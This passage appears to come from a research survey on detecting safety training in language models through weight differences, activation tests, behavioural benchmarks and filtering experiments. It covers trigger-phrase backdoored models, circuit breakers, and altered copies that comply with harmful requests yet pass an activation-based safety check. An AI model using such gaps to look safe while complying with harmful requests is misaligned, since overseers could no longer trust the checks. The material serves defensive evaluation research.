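Zhong and Raghunathan tested how much the base model matters, using models trained to misbehave when a secret phrase appears. When they subtracted the base model's weights, their method flagged at least 93% of the misbehaving answers in eight of nine set-ups and 67% in the ninth, with false alarms on less than 1% of ordinary conversations. They then analysed five of these models without subtraction, allowing false alarms on about 10% of ordinary conversations. The method still flagged every misbehaving answer from two of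 the models, but only 45%, 43% and 7% from the other three, and the 7% was no better than chance. They suspect that the random numbers that training started from obscure the later changes.

Even with the right base model, the difference combines every stage of post-training, and nothing in ΔW separates one stage from the next.

### Reading a topic from activations

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared a model's activations, rather than its weights, before and after fine-tuning. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through both versions, recorded the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens of each sample, and averaged the differences. They then looked for the words closest to this average shift and also added the shift to the model's activations while it generated text. For a model fine-tuned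 on false facts about baking cakes, the words closest to the shift included "culinary", although the web text had nothing to do with baking.

They did this for 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, and gave the results to an AI agent that could also ask both versions of each model five questions. The agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no access to the shift did so for 39%. Even the agent with access to the shift got most of the details right for only 30% of the models.

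The topic was easy to detect because every training example shared it, so a model could reduce its errors by always favouring it. Minder and colleagues then mixed 40,000 such examples with an equal number of ordinary web documents, and the agents mostly failed. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left "minimal or no detectable traces".

Refusal training usually resembles the diluted case, since refusal examples from CoCoNot made up only about 0.5% of Olmo 3's fine-tuning mix. This is consistent with Zhong and Raghunathan finding refusal directions in broadly trained models. Averaging over ordinary web text mostly hides a change that affects only responses to harmful requests, but splitting the weight difference into many parts and testing each on a million conversations can still reveal it.

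The order of training matters too. Minder and colleagues compared base models with versions given chat training and then narrow fine-tuning, and the agent still identified the narrow topic. If a hobbyist fine-tunes a chatbot on recipes, this method may detect only the recipe training.

### Messenger's test on 14 models

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, asked whether a model still has its safety training, and designed a test that can run without a base model. The 14 configurations came from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral). Seven were ordinary instruction models, two were base models, and five were copies that other people had altered to comply with harmful requests. The test works as follows:

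1. Write 16 pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless. One pair asks how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home.
2. Record the model's activations at the last token of each prompt, in layers between 40% and 80% of the way through the network.
3. Subtract the average harmless activation from the average harmful one to get a direction.
4. Measure how far each prompt's activation extends along that direction, which gives one score per prompt.
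5. Divide the gap between the average harmful and average harmless scores by the pooled standard deviation, a measure of the spread within the two groups. Use the layer where the result is largest.

If harmful prompts averaged 9, harmless ones averaged 1 and the pooled standard deviation was 2, the separation would be 4. Messenger takes a separation above 3.5 to mean that safety training is intact, and one below 2 to mean that none was detected. To compare these scores with behaviour, he gave each model 20 harmful requests and counted how often it complied.

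| Model | Separation | 95% interval | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.37 | 3.64–7.95 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.67 | 4.03–10.30 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.94 | 2.79–6.50 | 38% |
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 4.80 | 2.87–8.01 | 15% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 4.66 | 2.91–7.21 | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4.55 | 3.23–6.70 | 57% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1.39 | 0.95–2.74 | 95% |
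| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 0.69 | 0.76–2.70 | 75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (base) | 0.48 | 0.52–1.63 | 88% |
| Five altered copies | 1.32–5.45 | Varies | 82–100% |

The intervals come from recalculating the separation 1,000 times with random selections of the 16 pairs. They are wide, and the top score lies above its interval. This happens because the test uses the same prompts to find the direction that best separates them and to score the separation, which inflates the result. Only two of the seven instruction models have intervals with lower ends above 3.5.

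Messenger originally set the thresholds using these same 14 models. As a fairer check, he recalculated them from 13 models, classified the one left out, and repeated this for each model. This classified 10 of the 14 correctly (71%), while answering "intact" every time would have scored 50%. With so few models, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 45% to 88%.

Models with greater separation tended to comply less. The correlation was −0.546, so separation accounts for about 30% of the variation in compliance (0.546² ≈ 0.30). The correlation between the two rankings was weaker, at −0.423, and could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The compliance figures are rough because software counted refusals by searching for stock phrases near the start of each answer.

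### Changes the test misses

Two of the altered copies complied with nearly every request, yet their separations of 4.54 and 5.45 were well within the range of ordinary instruction models. For such cases, Messenger adds a second check, which requires the clean original model and compares its direction with the copy's. The copy fails if the cosine similarity between the two (1 means the same direction) is below 0.8 or if the separation has changed by more than 20%.

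He counts the copy with a separation of 4.54 as caught by this check. But the copy should have passed by the stated limits, because at the layer the test selects, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%. The similarity fell to 0.70 at some other layers.

The other copy passed both checks. Its separation stayed above 4 at every layer Messenger tried, and its direction still matched the original's. Fine-tuning had changed the model's answers but not how it separates harmful from harmless prompts, so an intact pattern doesn't show that a model still refuses. Messenger concludes that no test of this kind, which looks only at activations in the middle of the network, can detect such a change.

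The reference for the second check has to come from the same family as the model being tested, because Llama and Gemma models arrange their activations differently even when both are safe. One altered copy had no exact original to compare with, so Messenger used the closest published model. The similarity was only 0.38, but the imperfect match may explain some of the difference.

### The Mistral result

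Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 is an ordinary instruction model from its original developer, but the test found no safety training in it. This counts as one of the four errors in the 71% figure, because models in its category are expected to pass. Messenger argues that the test is right and the model is in the wrong category, because it complied with 95% of the harmful requests.

The model clearly refuses very little, but Mistral may have used no refusal examples, too few to have much effect, or examples about other kinds of request. The separation score would be low in each case, so the test can't support recording "no safety training" for this model in a survey. It would probably also be wrong to count the model as trained to refuse just because it is an instruction model.

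### Why a harm-related pattern doesn't identify its cause

A high score is also hard to interpret, because explosives and birdhouses differ in subject as well as in harmfulness. A model might distinguish them only because it learned in pretraining that weapons and woodwork appear in different kinds of text. The low scores of the two base models count against this explanation, but both are Llama models, so this evidence may not extend to other model families.

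Training can also produce the pattern without teaching a model to refuse. A guard model, which classifies requests rather than declining them, would presumably separate harmful from harmless prompts very well. Distillation may also pass a larger model's refusals on to a smaller one. The smaller model could then have a clear refusal direction even though its developer added no safety examples and never decided to do refusal training.

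### What repeated refusal openings leave behind

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) looked for a more specific trace in OLMo-2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute. Refusals tend to start the same way, often with "I" as in "I'm sorry", and the paper tested whether this repetition affects how the model represents refusals internally.

Suppose that a training example teaches the model to begin its answer with the word r. In the last layer, the gradient for that example is

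g = Wp − w_r

where p holds the model's current probabilities for each possible next token, W holds one output vector per token, and w_r is the vector for r. Training moves the activation against the gradient, and so towards w_r. If every refusal starts with "I", every example pushes towards the same vector, whether the request was about weapons or fraud.

Stable rank, the measure that showed a difference between models trained with Muon and Adam, can also measure how repetitive the first words of refusals are. Labunets proves that for a table of the first words in a set of refusals, stable rank equals 1/f, where f is the share of refusals that start with the most common word. If all 80 refusals in a set start with "I", the stable rank is 1. If the most common first word starts a quarter of them, it is 4, and if 16 first words are equally common, it is 16.

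He then compared how the model's activations on seven sets of harmful prompts differed from its average on harmless ones with how those activations would move after one tiny training step towards a refusal's first word. The differences and the movements both had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, although 60 prompts would allow up to 60. In a middle layer, steps towards a refusal moved the activations along the model's existing refusal direction, while steps towards random English words moved them the opposite way. The match was only partial, as the main axis of the training steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction.

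A fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence that the openings cause the pattern. Labunets paired the same 40 harmless chemistry questions with five sets of refusals, which used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words, and trained a separate copy of the model on each set until it refused at least 60% of the time. Copies trained on more varied openings had higher stable ranks, especially in the middle and later layers.

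It would be harder to infer from a low stable rank that the dataset was repetitive. In another of his tests, the refusals in the dataset had much more varied openings than the ones the model wrote. The model's geometry may therefore reflect how the model writes refusals more than the variety of the examples in the dataset.

OLMo-2 1B is convenient for this work because the Allen Institute released checkpoints from each stage of training, but it is small, and Labunets used only English prompts. His derivation covers supervised fine-tuning and only the first word of each refusal. He also trained on one example at a time, whereas developers normally mix refusals with thousands of other tasks. A model with hundreds of times as many parameters and several rounds of reinforcement learning might represent refusals differently. This would be hard to check on most large models because their developers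 don't release the intermediate checkpoints.

### Traces of adversarial training

The search for traces of adversarial training began with image classifiers. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues trained classifiers with and without adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to cause mistakes. They calculated how strongly each pixel affected the classifier's error. The resulting picture looked like noise for ordinary classifiers but followed edges and other recognisable features for adversarially trained ones.

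This comparison worked because the researchers had trained both kinds of classifier themselves and knew which was which. Pictures like these also have no direct equivalent for text, because a word such as "birdhouse" can't be changed slightly in the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter.

For language models, Zhong and Raghunathan provide some indirect evidence. They tested a "circuit breaker" model, which its developers had trained to disrupt its own activations when it starts to produce harmful content. Subtracting the weights gave directions that flagged 95% of the model's answers on harmful topics, with a false alarm rate below 1%. Circuit-breaker training acts on activations, as some adversarial training does, but it doesn't have to include a search for inputs that make the model fail. The result therefore shows that an unusual safety method can leave a strong trace in the weights,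 but it doesn't show that adversarial training leaves one.

They also found ten directions in Qwen, and five each in OLMo and Llama, that their annotating model described with the word "jailbreak" (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals). Training on disguised harmful requests could produce such directions, but so could ordinary training on role-play, which many disguised requests imitate.

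A direct test would need two language models with the same base, data and amount of training, only one of which was trained using a search for failures. Qu and colleagues compared Muon and Adam in roughly this way, but none of the four studies of language models in this section includes such a pair. Even with one, the difference might be hard to identify, because the disguised requests that developers find and add to the refusal data are just more refusal examples.

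### From "something changed" to "this method changed it"

An outsider with both the base and later versions of a model can easily tell that it was trained further, because any difference in the weights shows this. Without the base version, the paired-prompt test can suggest that the model has learned to treat harmful requests differently, but Mistral's result and the altered copies show how uncertain this conclusion is.

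Researchers can sometimes recover the topic of a model's fine-tuning from its weights, most clearly when the model was fine-tuned on one subject and published alongside its parent. The refusal directions in OLMo, Qwen and Llama, whose training covered a broad mix of subjects, are reasonable evidence that these models saw refusals during post-training. They don't show whether the developers wrote those refusals for safety, copied them from another model or included them by accident. Data filtering is even harder to detect because it happens before the base model exists, so there are no earlier weights to subtract.

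The exact training method is the hardest to recover from the weights, even for a fully documented model. Labunets measured the refusal direction in OLMo-2 1B after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimization and after reinforcement learning. The base model rarely refused and had no working refusal direction by his measure, while all the later versions refused nearly every harmful prompt. The later versions' refusal directions were closely aligned, and their stable ranks largely overlapped. Someone who had only the final weights could see that the model had learned to refuse, but could not tell from this direction whether the Allen Institute had stopped after fine-tuning or continued with the other two methods.

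## What a model's answers reveal about refusals and missing knowledge

A single question can test whether a model refuses, but several kinds of training, or software outside the model, can produce the same answer. Missing knowledge is even harder to interpret because the evidence is something the model doesn't write.

### Several causes of one refusal

If a chatbot replies "I can't help with that" when someone asks for a program that locks a hospital's files, the refusal could have several causes. The developer may have trained the model on written examples of such refusals, or on pairs of answers in which raters preferred the refusal. The model may have learned to refuse by training on the outputs of a larger, safety-trained model. The host may have added a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, telling the model to decline. Or a separate filter may have blocked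 the request and sent a stock reply.

With an open-weight model, an outsider can rule out a filter or system prompt as the cause of a refusal by running the weights alone. If the model still refuses, it learned to do so in training. Asking it more questions can't show whether it learned from written examples, preference pairs or imitation, since all three can teach a model the same words. With a closed model, an outsider usually can't rule out a filter.

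Imitation is a particular problem when counting adopters. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026, may be an example. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled it from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. This is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If it is true, someone surveying models might credit Z.ai with refusals that OpenAI and Anthropic trained into theirs.

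### How a benchmark scores refusals

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested GLM-5.2 soon after its release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes 30 single-message requests about offensive hacking, each stating a malicious or unauthorised purpose. Defenders and attackers often need the same code, so a model could reasonably answer a neutral request for it.

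A grading model classifies each answer as fully compliant or not, and the score is the percentage that fully comply. A low score suggests frequent refusals, although partial answers count the same as outright refusals. With 30 requests, each answer accounts for 3.3 percentage points of the score.

CAISI therefore measures detail separately. A rubric lists relevant keywords for each question, and the grader records the percentage that appear in the answer. A model that replies "Sure, here's how" and then gives only generalities would look compliant but score low on detail. CAISI also disguised the requests using 30 publicly known methods and reported the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the hacking requests, and its answers to the disguised versions tended to contain less detail.

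CAISI's biology questions are scored for compliance and detail but not for accuracy. A model whose developer had filtered dangerous biology out of its training data could therefore do badly by writing confident, detailed nonsense. The score would show that the model didn't refuse, but not that the filter had worked.

Results also depend heavily on how hard testers try. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models with good scores on standard safety benchmarks scored far lower under adversarial testing. A higher refusal rate in one model than in another is hard to interpret unless both were given the same test.

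### Conflicting results for GLM-5.2

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, also evaluated GLM-5.2 in 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model refused none of SaferAI's offensive-hacking or dual-use biology tasks (dual-use knowledge has both legitimate and harmful applications). That looks like a model without refusal training, but CAISI's results suggest otherwise:

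| Evaluator | Test | GLM-5.2's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 30 openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most |
| CAISI | Sensitive biology questions | Answered more than the US models tested, fewer than the other Chinese models |
| CAISI | 10 multi-step tasks in exploiting software flaws | Refused none |
| SaferAI | Offensive-hacking and dual-use biology tasks | Refused none |

In the multi-step tasks, the model works as an agent, using tools over up to 300 messages to exploit a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed before it refused or a safeguard blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused in any of the ten tasks. This is a small sample, and a model that refused 26% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of refusing none of the ten (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). But GLM-5.2 refused far more of the openly malicious requests,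 and CAISI concludes that its safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with hacking when nobody states a malicious purpose.

Several kinds of training could produce this pattern. Z.ai may have used only refusal examples in which someone had obvious bad intent. It may have trained refusals only in ordinary conversation, and they may not have carried over to work with tools. Later training on coding tasks may have weakened the model's tendency to refuse. Z.ai may also have decided that the model should help with exploits, since security researchers write them too. In each case Z.ai would have done some refusal training, so SaferAI's result can't support an entry of "none" in a survey. The result is good evidence that whatever training Z.ai did failed to cover the tasks SaferAI set.

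Z.ai's documents don't show whether the company trained GLM-5.2 to refuse requests. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for the model, but a framework describes how a company manages risks, and a developer can train a model to refuse without writing one.

Comparisons with other companies' models are also difficult. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it, and some of those refusals may have come from filters around the model. In CAISI's safeguard tests, the Claude and GPT models ran with their developers' filters on, as the public would use them, while GLM-5.2 ran without any, as it would on a user's own computer. This is a sensible way to compare what users can get from each model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training.

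CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, so a Z.ai filter could not have caused the refusals it recorded. It used the system prompt settings that Z.ai recommends, so there is a small chance that an instruction contributed. CAISI also warns that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results.

A result for one version of a model may not apply to the next. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company had trained this model to find security flaws. If GLM-5.3 refuses more than GLM-5.2, the cause could be the extra two weeks of safety work or any other change between the versions.

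### Why a model might lack knowledge

A refusal is at least an event that a tester can record. Successful data filtering leaves a model that doesn't know the answer, and models don't know things for many reasons. Suppose a model can't answer questions about how a virus adapts to a new host:

- The developer may have removed documents on the subject before pretraining.
- The developer may never have collected them, for example because they sit in journals behind a paywall.
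- The model may be too small to remember such details.
- The model may have learned them, and the developer may have suppressed them afterwards.

The model may also have learned the answer but refuse to give it. Testers can partly avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each option, which doesn't require it to write an answer.

### Matched models with and without filtering

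In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch to find out what filtering training data does. The models had the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters, and each trained on 550 billion tokens. The baseline model trained on unfiltered data. For the others, the researchers removed documents related to biological weapons and repeated a little of the remaining text to keep the number of tokens the same.

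The filter's first stage is a word search using a blocklist of key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 biology papers. About 92% of pretraining documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier removes any remaining documents it scores as too close to dangerous biology. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 graphics chips.

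O'Brien and colleagues compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document the blocklist catches. It removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of documents in a final stage that emphasised instructions and specialist subjects. The weak filter uses the classifier in that final stage, where it removed only 4.96%. Both filters remove many harmless documents, because the researchers preferred removing too much to missing something.

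The test of knowledge was WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Blind guessing among four options gives 25%, but a model that knows no biology could score 46% by always choosing the longest option. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 46% would seem to show that it knows 28% of them.

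The researchers therefore made two stricter tests. In one, they dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In the other, which had 1,076 questions, they showed the model no options and measured the probability it assigned to each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test. On the multiple-choice test, they did worse than the baseline, as intended, but still got more questions right than unfiltered models given circuit-breaker training on the subject after pretraining. The filtered models did not do noticeably worse on general subjects.

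Another experiment by O'Brien and colleagues shows that even careful scores can mislead. They added deliberately false biology documents to the training data, expecting the models to know even less, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. False documents shouldn't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

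The researchers can attribute the filtered models' missing knowledge to the filter because the unfiltered baseline learned the material with the same architecture and amount of training. The gap therefore can't be due to the models' size or to something missing from the original data. Outsiders who study an ordinary release have no unfiltered version to compare it with.

### Telling absence from suppression

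O'Brien and colleagues also gave filtered models and models with circuit breaking an open-book test, providing a paper's abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well because they could still read and use the information. The models with circuit breaking often failed.

The other difference appeared when they trained the models further. On text about the missing subject, the filtered models stayed resistant for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the models with only post-training safeguards. Training on unrelated text is more useful for diagnosis. After training on general encyclopedia articles, the filtered models still lacked the knowledge, but the models with circuit breaking quickly recovered it. The articles weren't about the tested biology, so the models with circuit breaking must have retained the knowledge.

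The table compares these results with those expected under the other explanations. The rows for filtering and circuit breaking are O'Brien and colleagues' findings, and the two rows between them are inferences.

| Reason for the gap | No help | Answer supplied in a passage | After training on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer filtered the data | Fails | Succeeds | Still fails |
| Developer never collected the data | Fails | Succeeds | Still fails |
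| Model is too small | Fails, as on other obscure subjects | Depends on how well it reads | Still fails |
| Circuit breaking after pretraining | Fails | Often fails | Recovers |

The first two rows are identical because in both cases the model never trained on the documents. Relearning can therefore help show that knowledge is absent from a model rather than hidden in it, but it can't show that anyone removed the documents on purpose. Comparing the model's scores across subjects can make small size a less likely explanation. If a model knows obscure facts about plant viruses but nothing about dangerous human ones, its size is probably not the reason, though a paywall might be if it covered the relevant journals.

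Developers can also combine methods. A filtered model with circuit breaking added would fail the open-book test, and an outsider might wrongly conclude that the developer had only suppressed the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues built such models and found them more resistant to several kinds of attack than models with either method alone, which gives other developers a reason to combine the methods.

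The experiments cover one subject and relatively weak models that were not trained to follow instructions. Relearning might look different in a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, whose data would include far more related science even after filtering.

### A filter that behaviour doesn't reveal

The open-weight model gpt-oss shows the opposite problem. Casper and colleagues write that Wallace and colleagues found filtering ineffective for this model. If so, a tester who looked for missing knowledge would find little and might record gpt-oss as unfiltered.

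The difference from *Deep Ignorance* may come from how the filters worked. O'Brien and colleagues removed more than 8% of all pretraining documents to filter out a single subject, and a developer who needs a competitive model may not accept that loss. Model size could also matter. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models, which may learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering.

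Even thorough filtering of some kinds of training data may have little visible effect on a model's answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as writing insults or going along with harmful requests. In two studies they discuss, models trained on data without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones, even after safety fine-tuning. A model's toxic replies are therefore poor evidence that its developer skipped filtering. Casper and colleagues report that filtering also seems less effective for niche scientific topics than for entire fields.

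A survey based on models' behaviour would count developers whose filters worked, along with some who never had the data to filter. It would miss developers like OpenAI if their filters had little effect. Researchers need a developer's own account to determine when filtering was first used, but only some developers mention filtering and few give details.

### Looking for a particular text

Instead of testing what a model knows, a researcher can ask whether it trained on a particular document. This is called membership inference. It relies on models usually being slightly better at predicting text they have trained on. The simplest version calculates the average log-probability the model gives to each token of the document:

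score = (1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens and xᵢ is the i-th token. If the score is above a threshold, the researcher guesses that the document was in the training data. But common phrases score high whether or not the model was trained on the document, so better methods compare the score with scores from reference models, some trained on the document and some not.

Researchers often report accuracy as the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training document scores higher than a randomly chosen document from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues found that existing methods barely beat guessing in most settings. They suggest that models see each document too few times to remember it well, and that documents outside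 the training data often overlap with those inside. Some earlier successes came from comparing old training documents with newer documents from outside the training data, so a method could do well just by recognising when a document was written.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tried a method that needs much more compute. They trained many reference models of up to a billion parameters, but the attack's AUC still stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Outsiders can rarely use this method because they would need to train similar reference models on similar data.

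With accuracy this low, a researcher learns very little when a method fails to flag a document. Suppose a method flags 15% of the documents a model trained on and 5% of those it didn't. If the researcher initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a virology paper was in the training data, and the method doesn't flag it, that probability falls only to 47%, since 0.85/(0.85 + 0.95) ≈ 0.47.

Testing many papers would help only if the errors were fairly independent, and a systematic weakness, such as poor detection of text that appeared only once in training, would affect every test. The training data might also have included a summary or translation with the same facts. Even a researcher who was certain that none of the papers were in the training data would not know whether the developer had filtered them out or never had them.

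## How unequal visibility distorts adoption lags

Technical reports, weight comparisons and behavioural tests all miss some developers who trained their models to refuse, but a configuration file reveals grouped-query attention in nearly every open-weight model that uses it. Even if the two techniques spread at the same speed, an observer could record very different lags. The size and sometimes the direction of the error depend on which lag the observer calculates.

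### The time to a given share

Suppose each developer has one current model. Let F(t) be the share of these models that use a technique t months after its publication, and let d be the detection rate. If d stays constant and the observer never records an adopter by mistake, then

observed share = d × F(t)

In an invented example, an attention variant and a safety-training method spread at the same rate. The share of developers who have adopted each after t months is F(t) = 1 − exp(−t/24), which gives 39% after a year, 63% after two years and an average lag of 24 months. An observer recognises every model that uses the attention variant (d = 1) but only 40% of those that use the safety method (d = 0.4).

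To find when the observed share reaches some level s, set d × F(t) equal to s and solve for t:

t = −24 ln(1 − s/d)

The observed share of the attention variant reaches 25% after 6.9 months. The safety method takes 23.5 months to reach the same observed share, because only 40% of its adoption is visible and its true share must therefore reach 62.5%. The observer would report a gap of almost 17 months between two techniques that spread identically. The observed share of the safety method also never reaches 50%, because it can't exceed 40%.

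The formula is most sensitive to the detection rate, d, when d is close to the target share. Raising d from 40% to 50% shortens the measured time to reach a one-quarter share by about seven months, while raising it from 90% to 100% shortens it by less than one month. Rough guesses about d are therefore least useful for the techniques that are hardest to detect.

### The first adopter and the delay before a report

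Now suppose that adopters appear at random, one every two months on average. An observer who recognises all of them sees the first after two months on average. An observer who recognises only 40% of them needs an average of 1/0.4 = 2.5 adopters to recognise one, which takes five months on average.

An observer who learns about safety training from technical reports has a further delay. If each report comes out three months after the model and the observer uses the report's date, every lag grows by three months:

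| Invented example, in months | All adopters detected | 40% detected | 40% detected, dated by a report three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adopter (average) | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Time until 25% of models | 6.9 | 23.5 | 26.5 |
| Time until 50% of models | 16.6 | Never | Never |
| Average lag, once every developer has adopted | 24 | 24 | 27 |

Using the model's release date instead removes the three months from finished records, but it doesn't help with the newest models, whose reports don't exist yet.

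### Why the average lag can come out right

The last row of the table shows that measurement doesn't always make the less visible technique appear slower. If detection doesn't depend on when a developer adopted, the detected adopters are a random sample of all adopters, so their average lag is an unbiased estimate. Missing the others only makes the estimate less precise. In this example, the standard error is 4.8 months if the observer detects all 25 adopters and 7.6 months if the observer detects ten.

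This result holds only if the observer waits until everyone who will ever adopt the technique has done so. Real studies stop earlier and leave out the slowest adopters. If the observer stops after 24 months, the average lag among adopters so far is 10 months instead of 24. That error is the same for both techniques if d is constant. But if reports on safety training arrive three months late, the observer misses everyone who adopted it in the last three months. The average lag for safety training then falls to 9 months, so the less visible technique appears to spread slightly faster.

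Whether a developer's documents reveal a method may also depend on when the developer adopted it. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), which applies one questionnaire to several developers' documents, groups its findings by model family partly because later releases explain alignment less. The documents for those releases concentrate on benchmark results, red-teaming (attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and new capabilities. A developer who added a method to the fourth model in a family may therefore be less likely to have described it than one who adopted it for the first.

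Suppose the true average lag is 24 months, and an observer detects 60% of those who adopt the safety method in its first two years but 20% of those who adopt it later. The measured average would be about 16 months, even with complete follow-up. If reporting improves over time, as it did for token counts in Türkoğlu's sample, the lag is overestimated instead. With 20% detection in the first two years and 60% afterwards, the measured average would be about 34 months. Large companies could cause a similar distortion if they adopt early and write longer reports.

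### Closed models and false adopters

The bias can also reverse because attention variants are hard to see in closed models. Of the 13 companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, only the five with open weights describe their architecture in detail. If an attention variant is equally common in open and closed models, a survey of the 13 companies' main models could detect it in at most 38% of the models that use it. If developers described a safety method in more than 38% of the models that use it, the safety method would appear to spread faster than the attention variant.

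Wrongly counting a company as an adopter has a similar effect. A company can exaggerate its safety work, and Casper and colleagues advise researchers to watch for "safety washing", which usually means presenting ordinary progress as progress in safety. An observer can also make the mistake when the company has exaggerated nothing, for instance by assuming that every model that refuses disguised requests was adversarially trained.

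If f is the share of non-adopters that the observer wrongly counts, the formula becomes:

observed share = d × F(t) + f × (1 − F(t))

With d = 0.4 and f = 0.2, the observed share in the invented example reaches 25% after 6.9 months, just as it would if the observer made no mistakes, because the false adopters happen to cancel out the missed ones at that point. If f is any higher, the safety method appears to spread faster than the attention variant. At f = 0.25, on the day the method is published, the observer would already count a quarter of models as using it.

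That absurd result suggests a researcher can check for false adopters by applying the same test to models released before anyone had published the technique. Apart from a few developers who may have invented it privately, any adopters the test finds among these models must be false, and their share gives an estimate of f.

Ecologists can make the same two kinds of error when they survey wildlife: they can overlook a frog or mistake one species for another. Miller et al. (2011) point out in *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* that most methods deal only with overlooked animals. The same criticism would apply to a survey of safety training that corrected only for developers who don't report it.

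### Where existing lag estimates come from

Published lag estimates mostly concern architecture, and they tend to start from techniques that succeeded. The most specific come from *What Actually Works*, an essay by lambpetros on a personal blog. It gives about 12 months from paper to standard practice for grouped-query attention, 24 for FlashAttention and 36 for mixture of experts, in which only some of a model's sub-networks run for each token. The essay suggests that the lag depends on how much work the technique takes to integrate. Grouped-query attention needs only a change to the model's definition, FlashAttention needs new kernels, and mixture of experts needs new systems for serving the model.

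The explanation is plausible, but the essay has only one main example for each level of cost, so these three lags can't test it. The endpoints are also a matter of judgement. For FlashAttention, the essay counts from the paper in May 2022 to the major releases of 2024, after PyTorch added the kernel's second version that January. It also mentions that some developers integrated the kernel by hand in 2022 and 2023, but an outsider can't tell from a model's files which ones did.

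The essay discusses ideas that failed to spread, including capsule networks and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks. These have no adoption lag because lambpetros found no large-scale use of them. The figures of 12, 24 and 36 months therefore cover only successful techniques and don't show how long a new technique will probably take.

Selecting only the architecture methods that succeeded also biases the comparison. Suppose researchers publish ten attention variants and ten safety methods in the same year, and three of each spread within 12 months while the rest never do. A study that starts from the architecture of current models will find only the three successful variants and report a lag of at most 12 months. If it takes its safety methods from a list of research proposals, it will include the seven that no one adopted. Capability methods will then appear to spread much faster than safety methods,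 even if the study detects every adopter.

Larger datasets often have the same problem. Barnett chose 36 innovations because Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 uses them. Epoch's *Origin and occurrence of LLM innovations* (2023) records where techniques began and which language models adopted them, but it took all its techniques from a survey of the field, which would favour ideas that had already attracted attention. The blog article *transformer architectures* starts instead from 53 models released between 2017 and 2025 and records the design choices and publication date of each. Readers can use it to calculate the share of models using a given choice in each year, but only for architecture.

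A fairer study would choose techniques by publication date. It could take every attention variant and every safety-training method from one year's major conferences and follow them all, including those nobody used, for the same period. It could then measure separately how many spread and how long they took.

No published study seems to date architectural and safety-training techniques by the same method in the same set of models. The nearest is gentic.news' *The Deployment Atlas*, an open dataset from 2026 that links the original paper on each technique to commercial products. It covers seven architectural techniques and nine alignment techniques, but not data filtering. Most of the alignment techniques are ways of learning from preferences or ratings, which developers use to make answers more helpful as well as to teach refusals, so their adoption lags can't be treated as lags for safety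 training.

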